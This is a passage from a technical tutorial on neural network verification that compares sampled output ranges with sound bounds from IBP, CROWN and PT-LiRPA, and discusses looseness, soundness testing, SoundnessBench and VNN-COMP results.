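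One of de Carvalho's test functions, the Easom function, has the same defect in a milder form. It is almost zero over a square 200 units wide, except for a well that reaches −1. The well occupies a smaller square with sides of length π, about one part in 4,000 of the area, so about 8% of samples of 10,000 points should miss it entirely and give an interval close to zero. De Carvalho sampled each of six standard two-input functions at between 10,000 and 500,000 points, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the ends of the intervals. The published averages do not reveal which intervals missed the well. For 10,000 points, the average 90% interval runs from −2.3 to −0.33, which contains −1. De Carvalho does not report how often the individual intervals contained the true minimum.

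High dimension causes the same failure even without a hidden spike. For the sum of 784 inputs, the power law with a = 784 is exact only for outputs up to 1, but the smallest of a million sampled outputs is around 353, where the law does not apply.

Extreme value statistics became known in neural network research through CLEVER, a score for image classifiers that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018. The score estimates how much an image must change before the classifier's answer can change. CLEVER samples inputs around the image in many batches, records the steepest gradient in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution estimates the local Lipschitz constant, which the Lipschitz bound on the shortfall also uses. The score is the classifier's lead over the next-best label divided by this estimate.

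The same year, Ian Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. His counterexample was gradient masking, where a network's gradients are zero or uninformative at most inputs although its output still changes. In an extreme case, the network first rounds every input to a few levels. Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the estimated slope is also zero and, judging by the score, no change of any size could alter the answer. Extrapolating from outputs fails on the tent for the same reason.

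### Sampled neuron ranges inside a linear relaxation

PT-LiRPA, the probabilistic method of Marzari and colleagues, uses samples for the neurons inside the network and leaves the output to linear relaxation. It replaces the IBP intervals that CROWN usually starts from as follows:

1. Draw n random inputs from the box and record the weighted sum going into every neuron.
2. For each neuron, take the smallest and largest of these sums.
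3. Widen this interval at both ends with the formula for the two most extreme values.
4. Run CROWN or a similar method with these intervals, and find the extremes of the resulting linear functions on the box.

On the two-input network, CROWN's output range is [−42, 24.3]. Using neuron ranges from 10,000 samples changes it to [−34.4, 24.2] without widening and [−34.9, 24.3] with widening. The true minimum output is −33. Nearly all of the improvement comes from a lower maximum for u₁, the sum going into the first neuron of the second layer. IBP gives a maximum of 28, while the true maximum is 22 and the sample maximum is 21.9. With exact ranges for all neurons, CROWN's lower limit would be −34.55, so the unwidened sample ranges make it slightly tighter than exact ranges would.

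The method works better than plain sampling when there are many inputs because of its final step. A linear function's extremes on a box are easy to compute exactly, so the method does not need a sample near the worst corner. It uses the sampled intervals only to approximate each ReLU.

For the digit classifier and image from the first section, adding PT-LiRPA to α-CROWN reduced the looseness on the first output from 1.45 to 1.16. The narrower ranges still contained the exact ones.

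Marzari and colleagues also measured the largest change per pixel for which each method could certify the classifier's answer. The table gives averages over ten images per network. CROWN's values are proven, and PT-LiRPA's have a stated confidence of 99%.

| Network | CROWN | CROWN with PT-LiRPA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0558 | 1.6 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0665 | 2.1 |
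| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0551 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0087 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0047 | 2.4 |

CROWN is an old baseline. Combining it with α-CROWN and two later refinements raised the certified change by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 on three digit-recognition networks. Randomised smoothing did better on the last network in the table, at 0.0063, but it adds random noise to the input and certifies the averaged answer, so strictly speaking it certifies a different classifier.

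### What PT-LiRPA's guarantee gives up

The paper offers two guarantees. The weaker one uses unwidened ranges and Wilks's result. With confidence ψ, the computed lower limit holds for at least a fraction R of the inputs. For a network with m neurons, the formula for the number of samples per neuron is

> n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

For the two-input network, Marzari and colleagues state that 10,000 samples are enough for R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99. But with four neurons, their formula requires about 24,000 samples per neuron, and 10,000 give only 71% confidence. The formula also carries over the one-extreme mistake, and correcting it raises the requirement to about 33,000 per neuron.

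The stronger guarantee is meant to hold for every input, with confidence 1 − 2mp, where p is the allowed failure probability at each end of each neuron's range. It depends on the extrapolation formula, where the journal version has the exponent −a instead of −1/a in the lemma, the theorem and the algorithm. This is an error, because the paper defines a as in the derivation above. The two exponents agree only for a = 1. For larger a, the printed formula widens the range too little, and the actual confidence at one end is (1 − p)^(a²) instead of 1 − p. With p = 0.05, this is 81% for a = 2 and less than 1% for a = 10.

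The figure for the worked example gives nine widened ends for the four neurons and the output, not counting one that is exactly zero. Three still fall short of the true extremes, which leaves their ranges too narrow: 6.99 instead of 7, 19.92 instead of 20, and 18.83 instead of 18.86. Marzari and colleagues cite the last as a reason not to apply the extrapolation directly to the output. Three other widened ends lie beyond the limits that IBP already guarantees. Keeping the tighter of the two values would be just as safe and take no extra work.

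The method also has to estimate a from the sample. It sorts the n values, takes the ν-th smallest with ν = n^0.85, and computes

> a ≈ ln ν / ln((Y_ν − Y₃)/(Y₃ − Y₂))

For the sum of 784 inputs and a million samples, this gives an exponent of around 3, while the true exponent is 784. Even with the correct formula, a nominal 99% limit would contain the true minimum only about half the time, and with the printed formula it almost never would. Such sums occur in the first layer of a network, where each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs. IBP gives the exact range of these neurons, so there is no reason to sample them.

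One table in the paper lists a "mean distance error" for the neuron ranges. This error fell from 10.2% to 8.3% on average as the sample grew from 10,000 to 350,000. It is the size of the widening relative to the smallest sampled value, not a measured distance to the true minimum, so a small error does not show that the widened range is correct.

For a given p, the guarantee also weakens as the number of neurons grows. On the two-layer digit network, PT-LiRPA's output ranges were tighter than α-CROWN's when p was at least 0.005 and looser when it was smaller. But that network has at least 1,024 neurons, so at p = 0.005 the promised confidence, 1 − 2mp, is below zero and guarantees nothing. A joint confidence of 99% requires a p of about 5 in a million. Marzari and colleagues state that the certified changes in the table above meet this condition, but it is hard to see how the neuron ranges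 could have met it and stayed tight.

The theorem therefore does not explain the good agreement with the exact solver, which is an empirical result. The method can fail, for example on a network that subtracts 0.5 from the tent and applies one more ReLU. The output is zero except near the peak of the tent, where it reaches 0.5. If a million samples all miss the tent, the last neuron's input is −0.5 for every sample, so PT-LiRPA would treat the neuron as always off and return an upper limit of 0. CROWN with IBP's intervals would return a very wide range that contains 0.5.

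### Output sets with a stated probability

Other recent methods also build an output set from samples and give a probability that it contains a new output. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that label every pixel of an image. These networks are too large for existing exact verifiers.

Conformal inference reduces each sampled output to a single score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from a fixed centre. The largest score, or one slightly below it, becomes the threshold. The guarantee has two levels, like Wilks's: with a certain confidence, at least a fraction 1 − ε of random inputs produce scores within the threshold. If the threshold is the largest of n scores, the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same as in the one-extreme formula.

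Here that formula is correct because only the largest distance matters. The same method works for a single output, using the largest distance from a centre chosen in advance or from a separate sample. Covering 99.9% of outputs with 99% confidence then takes 4,603 samples instead of 6,636, but the interval must extend equally far on both sides of the centre, so it may be wider than necessary.

When a network has many outputs, combining a separate interval for each gives a set that is far too large. Hashemi and colleagues instead build a convex shape around a set of sampled outputs and add a step to the network that clips its output to this shape. The clipped output always stays inside the shape, so they only need a statistical bound on the error that clipping causes. They widen the shape by this bound to get the final set.

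Here, a pixel is robust if its label stays the same under every allowed change to the image. A set that covers a fraction 1 − ε of random changes cannot show that a pixel is robust, because the label may still flip under the remaining changes, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, study which outputs a user can get from a language or image model by varying the prompt. They measure a property of each output, such as the length of a text, and divide its possible values into N bins. A bin that random prompts reach with probability at least p stays empty in n samples with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all bins, the samples reach every such bin with confidence 1 − δ if

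> n ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

and n is at least N. For 20 bins, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 600 samples are enough. As with Wilks's formula, the number does not depend on how large or complicated the model is.

The theorem ignores bins with a probability below p, so it implies only that random prompts from the chosen distribution rarely produce a target outside the sampled set. A carefully written prompt might still produce one. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless draw the stronger conclusion that such a target is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ, which does not follow from the theorem.

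## Telling a loose bound from an insufficient sample

When a verified range is much wider than the sampled range, the bound may be loose, the sample may have missed the extremes, or both. At each end of a sound verified range,

> gap = overshoot of the bound + shortfall of the sample

where the overshoot is the distance from the verified end to the true extreme. Neither term can be negative, so neither can be larger than the gap. In the two-input network, IBP's lower limit of −56 and the 25-point grid's minimum of −30 leave a gap of 26. Because the true minimum is −33, we know that 23 of this is overshoot and 3 is shortfall. Without the true minimum, we would know only that each is between 0 and 26.

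A small gap therefore proves that the bound is tight and that the sampled range covers nearly all of the true range. The ratio of verified width to sampled width is the product of two factors, verified width over true width and true width over sampled width. Neither factor can be below 1, so if the product is close to 1, both factors are too. If the ratio is 1.002, as it was for α-CROWN on Fingerhut and colleagues' networks, the verified range is at most 0.2% wider than the true range, and the sampled range is at least 99.8% as wide as the true range. This conclusion needs no confidence level and holds for any sample, regardless of its size or how it was chosen. It requires a sound bound, because an unsound range can also lie close to the sampled range.

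You cannot tell from a large ratio alone whether the bound is loose, the sample is insufficient, or both. For the sum of 784 inputs, a million random samples gave a ratio of 10 although the bound was exact. For the network that rotates a square by 45 degrees eight times, the same number of samples would give a ratio of 16, nearly all of it from looseness in the IBP bound.

### Proving that a bound is loose

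CROWN's lower limit for the two-input network is −42. Since this limit is sound, no input gives an output below −42, and IBP's −56 is at least 14 too low.

Samples alone cannot prove that the network's output never reaches −56, however many there are. For any finite sample, adding a narrow, downward-pointing tent between the sampled inputs, deep enough to reach −56, gives a new network with the same output as the original at every sampled input. A fine enough grid of samples can rule out −56 when combined with a proven Lipschitz constant, but that constant is already a guarantee about every input.

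The same limitation applies to directed search. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, points out that a failed attack on a classifier does not show that the classifier is safe. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, treat sampling as a way to find violations but not to give formal guarantees.

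A tighter sound range and a sample together put limits on the looseness:

> verified width / tighter verified width ≤ looseness ≤ verified width / sampled width

With CROWN as the tighter method and the 25-point grid as the sample, this gives 88/66.3 ≤ looseness ≤ 88/48 for IBP, so the looseness is between 1.33 and 1.83. The actual value is 1.70. Using an exact solver instead of CROWN would make the lower limit equal to the actual looseness.

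Failing to find a tighter bound with a second method doesn't show that the first bound is tight, because the second method may be loose too. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* also bounds the two-input network with a forward version of linear relaxation, which carries linear functions from the inputs towards the output. This version bounds b₁ and b₂ separately before combining them, and its lower limit is −56, the same as IBP's. Someone who compared only these two methods might wrongly conclude that −56 was close to the true minimum.

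A more elaborate method can even give a worse bound. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) tested several methods on an image classifier trained to have narrow IBP ranges. Each method computed a lower limit on the margin, which is the right label's score minus another label's. IBP's limit was 2.13 on average. CROWN, starting from the same neuron ranges, gave −12.0 with its default slopes and 2.15 with slopes chosen so that its linear bounds could never be looser than IBP's constant ones.

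The auto_LiRPA library can run IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN on the same network, which makes it easy to keep the tightest limit at each end of the output range.

### Splitting the input domain

Splitting the box into parts and running IBP on each can tighten the bound without a different method. Each run gives a sound range for its part. Every input lies in some part, so the interval from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit is sound for the whole box.

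The table shows the result for the two-input network when the box is cut at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−8, 12] | [0, 10] |
| [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−40, 14] | [−30, 6.29] |
| [−2, 0] | [1, 3] | [−4, 24] | [5.5, 18] |
| [0, 2] | [1, 3] | [−54, 26] | [−33, 18.86] |

In the last part, for example, z₁ is in [1, 7] and z₂ is in [−2, 12], so a₁ is in [1, 7] and a₂ is in [0, 12]. Then u₁ is in [−20, 28] and u₂ is in [2, 26], so the output −2b₁ + b₂ is between −56 + 2 = −54 and 26.

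The combined range of [−54, 26] proves that the original upper limit of 32 is at least 6 too high and the original lower limit of −56 is at least 2 too low.

Both ends of the combined range come from the last part, so splitting another part would not help yet. Cutting the last part into four again, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, changes its range to [−42, 23]. The upper end for the whole box is now 24, from the part with x₁ in [−2, 0] and x₂ in [1, 3]. After nine runs of IBP, counting the first on the whole box, the verified range is [−42, 24], slightly tighter than CROWN's range of [−42, 24.3] without splitting.

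The two techniques also work together. When x₁ is in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], neuron a₁ is always on, so CROWN needs no approximation for it. Choosing a slope of 0.2 for the lower bound on a₂ gives

> y ≥ −(22/3)·x₁ − 70/3

which is at least −38 on this part. The other three parts have higher lower limits. With a slope of about 0.05 for b₁, the same part has an upper limit of 19.3, and the highest upper limit is 20, from the part with x₁ in [−2, 0] and x₂ in [1, 3]. The range for the whole box is then [−38, 20], so CROWN's original limits were also loose, by at least 4 at each end.

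Halving every side of the box produces four parts when the network has two inputs and 2^d parts when it has d inputs. With many inputs, verifiers therefore split one input at a time or split on whether a neuron is on or off. The exact solution worked out by hand in the first section used neuron splits.

### Where looseness comes from

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give loose bounds because it ignores dependence between neurons. Suppose two neurons both have the value x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but IBP gives [−1, 1] because it allows one neuron to be 1 while the other is 0. If we split the input range in half, each half gives [−0.5, 0.5]. Splitting tightens the bound because the error is proportional to the width of the input range.

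*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) points out that linear bounds capture dependencies like the one in x − x, so CROWN would compute that expression as 0. But CROWN still approximates each ReLU separately, so it loses information about which combinations of neuron values can occur.

That loss limits how much choosing better slopes can help. Tang describes earlier experiments in which even solving this kind of relaxation exactly did little to close the gap to the true minimum. Methods that approximate several neurons jointly are designed to avoid this limit. Khalife and colleagues reduce looseness in ReLU networks in a similar way, by adding constraints that link neurons and by tightening each neuron's range first.

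The same problem can arise after the network's last layer. If one score lies in [2, 8] and another in [0, 5], subtracting the second range from the first shows only that the difference is at least −3. But if the scores rise and fall together, the difference may never be below 1. It is better to give the verifier the difference itself as the output. *TorchLean* notes that the best choice of relaxation can depend on the quantity being bounded.

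Error accumulates over layers because a range that is too wide in one layer widens the ranges in later layers. In the two-input network, IBP's ranges for z₁ and z₂ are exact. In the next layer, IBP gives [−36, 28] for u₁, whose true range is [−36, 22], and [0, 32] for u₂, whose true range is [0, 20]. The looseness is therefore 1.10 for u₁ and 1.60 for u₂, and it reaches 1.70 at the output.

Linear relaxation has the same problem because the triangle around each ReLU depends on the neuron's range. A wider range makes a larger triangle, which can loosen the bounds in every later layer.

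### How the error grows with depth and input radius

In *The Cost of Relaxation*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) replaced every ReLU in a network with the long side of its triangle, which makes the network linear. For a neuron whose weighted sum lies between l and u, this side has slope q = u/(u − l), which is 0.4375 for b₁ in the two-input network. They measured the largest difference between the relaxed and original networks' outputs at the same input.

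The paper derives a lower bound on the worst difference over the input domain. The bound contains the products of the weights and the slopes q over all later layers, so it grows exponentially with depth if every weight times its slope has magnitude at least 1.

They also generated 30 random networks with 100 inputs, each one layer deeper than the last. The average difference grew roughly exponentially with depth. As a share of IBP's upper limit, it grew by about the same amount with each layer, so larger outputs in deeper networks do not fully explain the growth.

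The experiment does not test the theorem's condition, though. The random weights lie between −1 and 1 and q is at most 1, so a weight times its slope practically never reaches 1 in absolute value. The growth presumably comes from adding up the errors of many neurons in each layer. Papamichail and colleagues computed the relaxation for inputs within 0.025 of zero, but according to the paper they measured the average on inputs up to 1 from zero, where the relaxation is not guaranteed to be valid.

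The experiment on input radius used two trained image classifiers, one with a single hidden layer and one with two, and one image per class. The box around each image widened in steps of 0.1, up to a radius of 1, with 10,000 random inputs per box. The average difference grew linearly with the radius for every image. This fits the x − x example, where halving the box halves the error. At a radius of 0.5 and above, the relaxed network disagreed with the original about the label on nearly every input.

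These figures measure the error at individual inputs, which is not the same as the looseness of a verified range. (Papamichail and colleagues also call these relaxations "unsound" because they allow outputs that the network cannot produce. In the terms used here, a range with this property can still be sound.)

Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring looseness in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*. On 96 classifiers of handwritten digits, they computed the limits for every neuron twice, once with an exact solver and once with a linear program that relaxes each ReLU to the full triangle around it. Most of the limits were very similar. The worst case was in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the relaxed limit was twice the exact one. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

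Badilla and colleagues gave the solver one hour per limit and, if it ran out of time, used the best limit it had proved so far. Some of the "exact" limits may therefore be loose, and if so, the relaxed limits are even looser than reported.

Tang found that a bound's looseness can depend heavily on a trained network's weights and layer sizes as well as its depth. A ratio measured on one network is therefore a poor guide to another, even if both have the same number of layers.

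### When the gap matters

Many people compute an output range to check a requirement, such as a limit that the output must not cross. The size of the gap between the verified bound and the sampled outputs then matters less than where the limit lies.

If the whole verified range meets the requirement, the requirement holds, however wide the gap between the verified range and the sampled outputs. For example, if the two-input network's output must stay below 35, IBP's upper limit of 32 proves that it does, so there is no need to find out why that limit is higher than 18, the largest output at the four corners.

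If a sampled output breaks the requirement, the network does not meet it, whatever the bound. For example, gradient descent found an output of −32.985, which disproves the claim that the output stays above −25.

The gap between the sampled extreme and the verified bound matters when the required limit lies between them. Suppose the output must stay above −40. The descent reached only −32.985, so it found no violation, but the lower bounds from IBP (−56) and CROWN (−42) are too loose to prove the requirement. Running CROWN on the four parts proves it, with a lower bound of −38. That bound would not be enough if the output had to stay above −35. This stricter requirement also holds, since the true minimum is −33, but proving it would take further splitting or an exact solver.

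Marzari and colleagues describe how verifiers automate this when checking whether an output is always positive. If the lower limit is above zero, the output is always positive. If the limits lie on both sides of zero, the verifier typically uses branch and bound.

### What to do about a large gap

The following procedure starts with the cheapest steps:

1. Compare the requirement with both ranges. Stop if the verified range proves it or a sampled output disproves it.
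2. Widen the sampled range by directed search at the end that matters, and check the requirement again.
3. Tighten the verified range at that end, first with CROWN, then with optimised slopes, then by splitting the part that sets the limit.
4. Record how far each range moved. The distance the sampled end moved outwards is a minimum for the original shortfall. The distance the verified end moved inwards is a minimum for the original overshoot.
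5. Repeat until the remaining gap no longer affects the decision or the computing budget runs out.

The table applies these steps to the two-input network, starting from the four corners and IBP.

| Step | Sampled range | Verified range | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [−18, 18] | [−56, 32] | 38 | 14 |
| Gradient descent and ascent | [−32.985, 18.86] | [−56, 32] | 23.0 | 13.1 |
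| CROWN | [−32.985, 18.86] | [−42, 24.3] | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| CROWN on four parts, tuned slopes | [−32.985, 18.86] | [−38, 20] | 5.0 | 1.1 |

Of the original gap of 38 at the lower end, at least 15 came from the sample falling short and at least 18 from the bound being too low. The remaining 5 could come from either. At the upper end, the sample fell short by at least 0.86 and the bound was too high by at least 12, and the remaining 1.1 could come from either. Any use that can tolerate an error of 5 needs no further work. The two ranges now also put IBP's looseness on the whole box between 1.52 and 1.70.

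If neither range moves, the cause of the gap remains unknown. The search may have stopped at a local optimum, or the bounding methods may share a weakness. It makes sense to try a different method before running the same one for longer. For example, if α-CROWN has stopped improving, splitting is more promising than adjusting the slopes further, because it makes the triangles themselves smaller.

LeCates and Wu describe α-CROWN as optimising its slopes separately for the lower and upper bounds, so checking a requirement that has only an upper or only a lower limit takes one run instead of two.

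The order also depends on how long each method takes. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports that, on one graphics processor, IBP takes 0.006 seconds per image, CROWN takes 0.011 seconds when it uses IBP's neuron ranges, and CROWN takes 0.25 seconds when it computes the neuron ranges itself.

Computing tighter neuron ranges is not always worthwhile. Badilla and colleagues gave an exact solver different neuron ranges and used it to search for small image changes that would alter a classifier's answer. The solver came within 1% of a proven optimum more often with the relaxed ranges than with the exact ones, except on the deepest networks.

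## What samples can show about soundness

Attributing a gap to looseness or shortfall assumes that the verified range is sound. Random samples can disprove this assumption, because a single output outside the range is enough to show that the range is unsound. They cannot prove it, however many outputs fall inside the range, because an untested input may still produce an output outside it.

Samples provide even less evidence about the verifier as a whole. A range can be correct even if the program that computed it has a bug, and a program that handles one kind of layer correctly may mishandle another.

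### Confirming a violation

Suppose a sampled output lies below the verified minimum. Before blaming the verifier, it makes sense to check three other explanations:

- The input may lie slightly outside the box. Clipping it to the limits and running the network again settles this.
- The difference may be rounding error. Running the input in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic shows how much rounding matters for this network. If the two outputs differ by a millionth and the violation is 0.2, rounding is not the cause.
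- The verifier and the sampler may use different copies of the network. To find out, run the verifier on a box that contains only this one input. Every neuron then has a single value, so IBP and CROWN return the output of the verifier's own copy, up to rounding.

If the verifier's output for the single input also lies below its minimum for the whole box, its two results contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong regardless of what the sampler did.

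### A bound that is slightly wrong

Suppose a faulty verifier reports a lower bound of −32.8 for the two-input network, whose true minimum is −33. Only about 1.8 inputs in 100,000 give an output below −32.8, according to the formula for the triangle around the minimum.

| Test | Runs of the network | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random samples | 10,000 | 17% |
| Uniform random samples | 166,000 | 95% |
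| Uniform random samples | 1,000,000 | over 99.99999% |
| Gradient descent from (1, 1) | 17 | certain |
| The single input (2, 1.5) | 1 | certain |

The faulty bound also looks better than a correct one. The lowest of 10,000 outputs is about −32.6 on average, only about 0.2 from the faulty bound, while CROWN's correct bound of −42 leaves a gap of more than 9. A very small gap can mean that the bound is tight or that it is too tight to be correct. A directed search at that end of the range can check this with little compute.

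With many inputs, random samples can miss even a gross error. For the sum of 784 inputs, a million random samples give a range of about [353, 431]. If a faulty verifier reported [300, 480], every sample would lie inside and the measured ratio would be 2.3. The correct range, [0, 784], has a ratio of 10. By the rule of three, the million samples show with 95% confidence that at most 3 inputs in a million give outputs outside [300, 480], which is true, but they don't show how far outside those outputs can be.

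### Why a loose method hides mistakes

Sampled outputs can expose a bug only if it puts the verified lower bound above the true minimum or the upper bound below the true maximum. IBP's lower bound for the two-input network is 23 below the true minimum, so a bug could raise it by up to 23 and no output would fall below it.

For example, suppose a bug gives the neuron sum z₁ the range [−5, 5] instead of [−5, 7]. IBP then returns [−40, 28] for the output. This still contains the true range of [−33, 18.86], so no sample of outputs can expose the bug. CROWN uses the neuron ranges to draw its triangles, and with the same bug its lower bound becomes −30.9, which is above the true minimum. About one random input in 480 gives an output below that bound, so sampling can expose the bug.

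**Checking every neuron** can also reveal this bug. The sampler can record the sum going into each neuron and compare it with the verifier's range for that neuron. In the example, z₁ exceeds 5 on a sixteenth of the box, so a few dozen samples are almost certain to expose the error. The comparison also shows which layer the error starts in.

Two inputs are enough to test a first-layer neuron's range exactly, even when the network has hundreds of input variables, so random samples are unnecessary there. The sign rule that IBP uses gives both inputs, one that produces the neuron's largest possible sum and one that produces its smallest.

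Mistakes are easier to detect on a smaller box, where the bounds are closer to the true range. For inputs within 0.1 of (1, 1) in each direction, no neuron switches on or off, so the two-input network is linear and its true range is [−17.1, −8.9]. IBP gives [−19.5, −6.5], which overshoots by 2.4 at each end, compared with 23 and 13 on the full box. CROWN is exact on the small box, so if its computed bounds differ from the true range by more than rounding error, there is a bug.

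When the box shrinks to a single point, IBP is exact too, so its bounds should match the network's output. Comparing the two exposes misread weights, missing biases and wrongly connected layers. It doesn't reveal whether the program mixes up the lower and upper limits of an input with a negative weight, because the two limits are equal. It also misses errors in the approximation of the ReLU, which is never used at a single point because no neuron can be both on and off there. It is therefore best to test boxes of several sizes.

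**Networks with a known range** allow the verified range to be compared with the true range instead of with a sample. The range is known for the two-input network and for any network without negative weights, whose extremes are at the lowest and highest corners. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SAT ReLU, a set of test problems in the competition by Edoardo Manino that uses logical formulas for the same purpose. Each network encodes a formula with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables, and its output can reach 1 under a given side condition only if some assignment makes the formula true. Manino generated 50 formulas that can be true and 50 that cannot, so the right answer to every problem was known in advance.

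### SoundnessBench

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give a wrong answer at an input known only to the researchers. Each network sorts its inputs into two classes, and the verifier must decide whether the class stays the same everywhere in a box around a given input.

Zhou and colleagues trained the network to give the wrong answer at one chosen input near a corner of the box, and the right answer at all the most promising inputs from a gradient-based attack. They kept a planted counterexample only if much stronger attacks also failed to find any wrong answer in its box. One of these attacks used 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each.

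The benchmark contains 206 planted counterexamples across 26 networks with 10 to 75 inputs. Every coordinate of a planted counterexample lies in the outermost 1% of its interval. With 25 inputs, a random point lands in that corner with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so sampling has practically no chance of finding the counterexample. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary problems, so that developers cannot assume every problem has a counterexample.

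Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou) with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. The table gives the number of planted problems that each verifier wrongly reported as verified. Where there are two numbers, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second is for splitting on inputs.

| Type of network | Planted problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 | PyRAT |
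|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 20 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh activation | 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 | unsupported | unsupported |
| All others | 148 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the first three rows are not evidence of soundness. They all belong to verifiers that also verified no ordinary problems on that type of network, and a verifier that never answers "verified" cannot give a false result. On these three types, every verifier that proved anything also gave false results. The last row is more reassuring because α,β-CROWN verified between 10% and 75% of the ordinary problems on those networks, depending on the network type and the splitting method, and gave no false results on the planted ones.

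The false results of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values in the window at each position. The auto_LiRPA library, which both verifiers use, treated every window as moving by its own width, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when a window moved by a different amount. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. Verifiers that share code can share its bugs, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a result is correct.

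Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

The exact counts are less certain than the existence of the bugs. An appendix on repeated runs describes false results by α,β-CROWN on a pooling network, but the main results list no usable planted counterexample for that network.

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug had to be before the benchmark caught it, using four of the networks. One bug shrank the input box and all neuron ranges towards their values at the centre. The first false result appeared at 26% to 50% shrinkage, depending on the network and verifier. Another bug randomly discarded some of the cases that branch and bound creates, and the first false result appeared at a discard rate of 38% to 45%.

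These thresholds are high, considering that shrinking the box by 3% already excludes the planted input where the network goes wrong. Presumably the bounds were still too loose to prove anything within 100 seconds, which hid the bug, as in the IBP example. On these networks, a verifier that lost a third of its cases would have passed.

### Wrong results in competitions

VNN-COMP has mostly checked verifiers against each other. If one verifier reports that a requirement holds and another finds a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see which is right. But if no verifier finds a counterexample, a false result goes unnoticed.

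In 2023, Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in a set of vision transformer problems, and no competitor could refute any of them. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set, had already removed most problems for which a gradient-based attack found a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external solver. The 2023 version of Marabou then failed on 19 of the 20 transformer problems in SoundnessBench.

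The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample. A correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, but the organisers did not use the known answers for scoring. A false "verified" result counted as incorrect only if a competitor produced a valid counterexample, so it could have earned points if the counterexample was hard to find. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers in future competitions.

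The organisers counted incorrect results in two ways. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to break the requirement when they ran it on their own machine. The second rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. The counts cover the 16 problem sets in the main track and include reported violations without a valid counterexample.

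| Verifier | Incorrect, strict rule | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict rule, all of these results except one by NeuralSAT came from 13 sets of problems other than SoundnessBench, so the organisers penalised at most one result on SoundnessBench.

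SobolBox has by far the most incorrect results. It is a sampling program that runs the network on evenly spread points, refines the lowest and highest outputs with a local search, and reports a requirement as verified if the resulting range meets it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

On the SAT ReLU problems, SobolBox had 33 incorrect results and did not correctly verify any. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100. On 1,080 sentence classification problems with 30 inputs each, α,β-CROWN verified 433 and reported counterexamples for the other 647. The strict rule accepted 795 "verified" answers from SobolBox on these problems. If α,β-CROWN's counterexamples are valid, at least 362 of those answers are wrong.

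A similar conflict decided the ranking on 200 image classification problems. NNV came first under the strict rule with 190 problems verified, but α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two programs must disagree on at least 19. NNV also has 19 incorrect results in total once the tolerance applies. The conflict may arise because NNV can check larger networks with conformal inference, which guarantees only that most random inputs meet the requirement.

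### Rounding in the deployed network

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. Suppose a neuron adds the three fixed numbers 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1, so [1, 1] is a sound range for the real-number network. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, adding the numbers in this order gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1.

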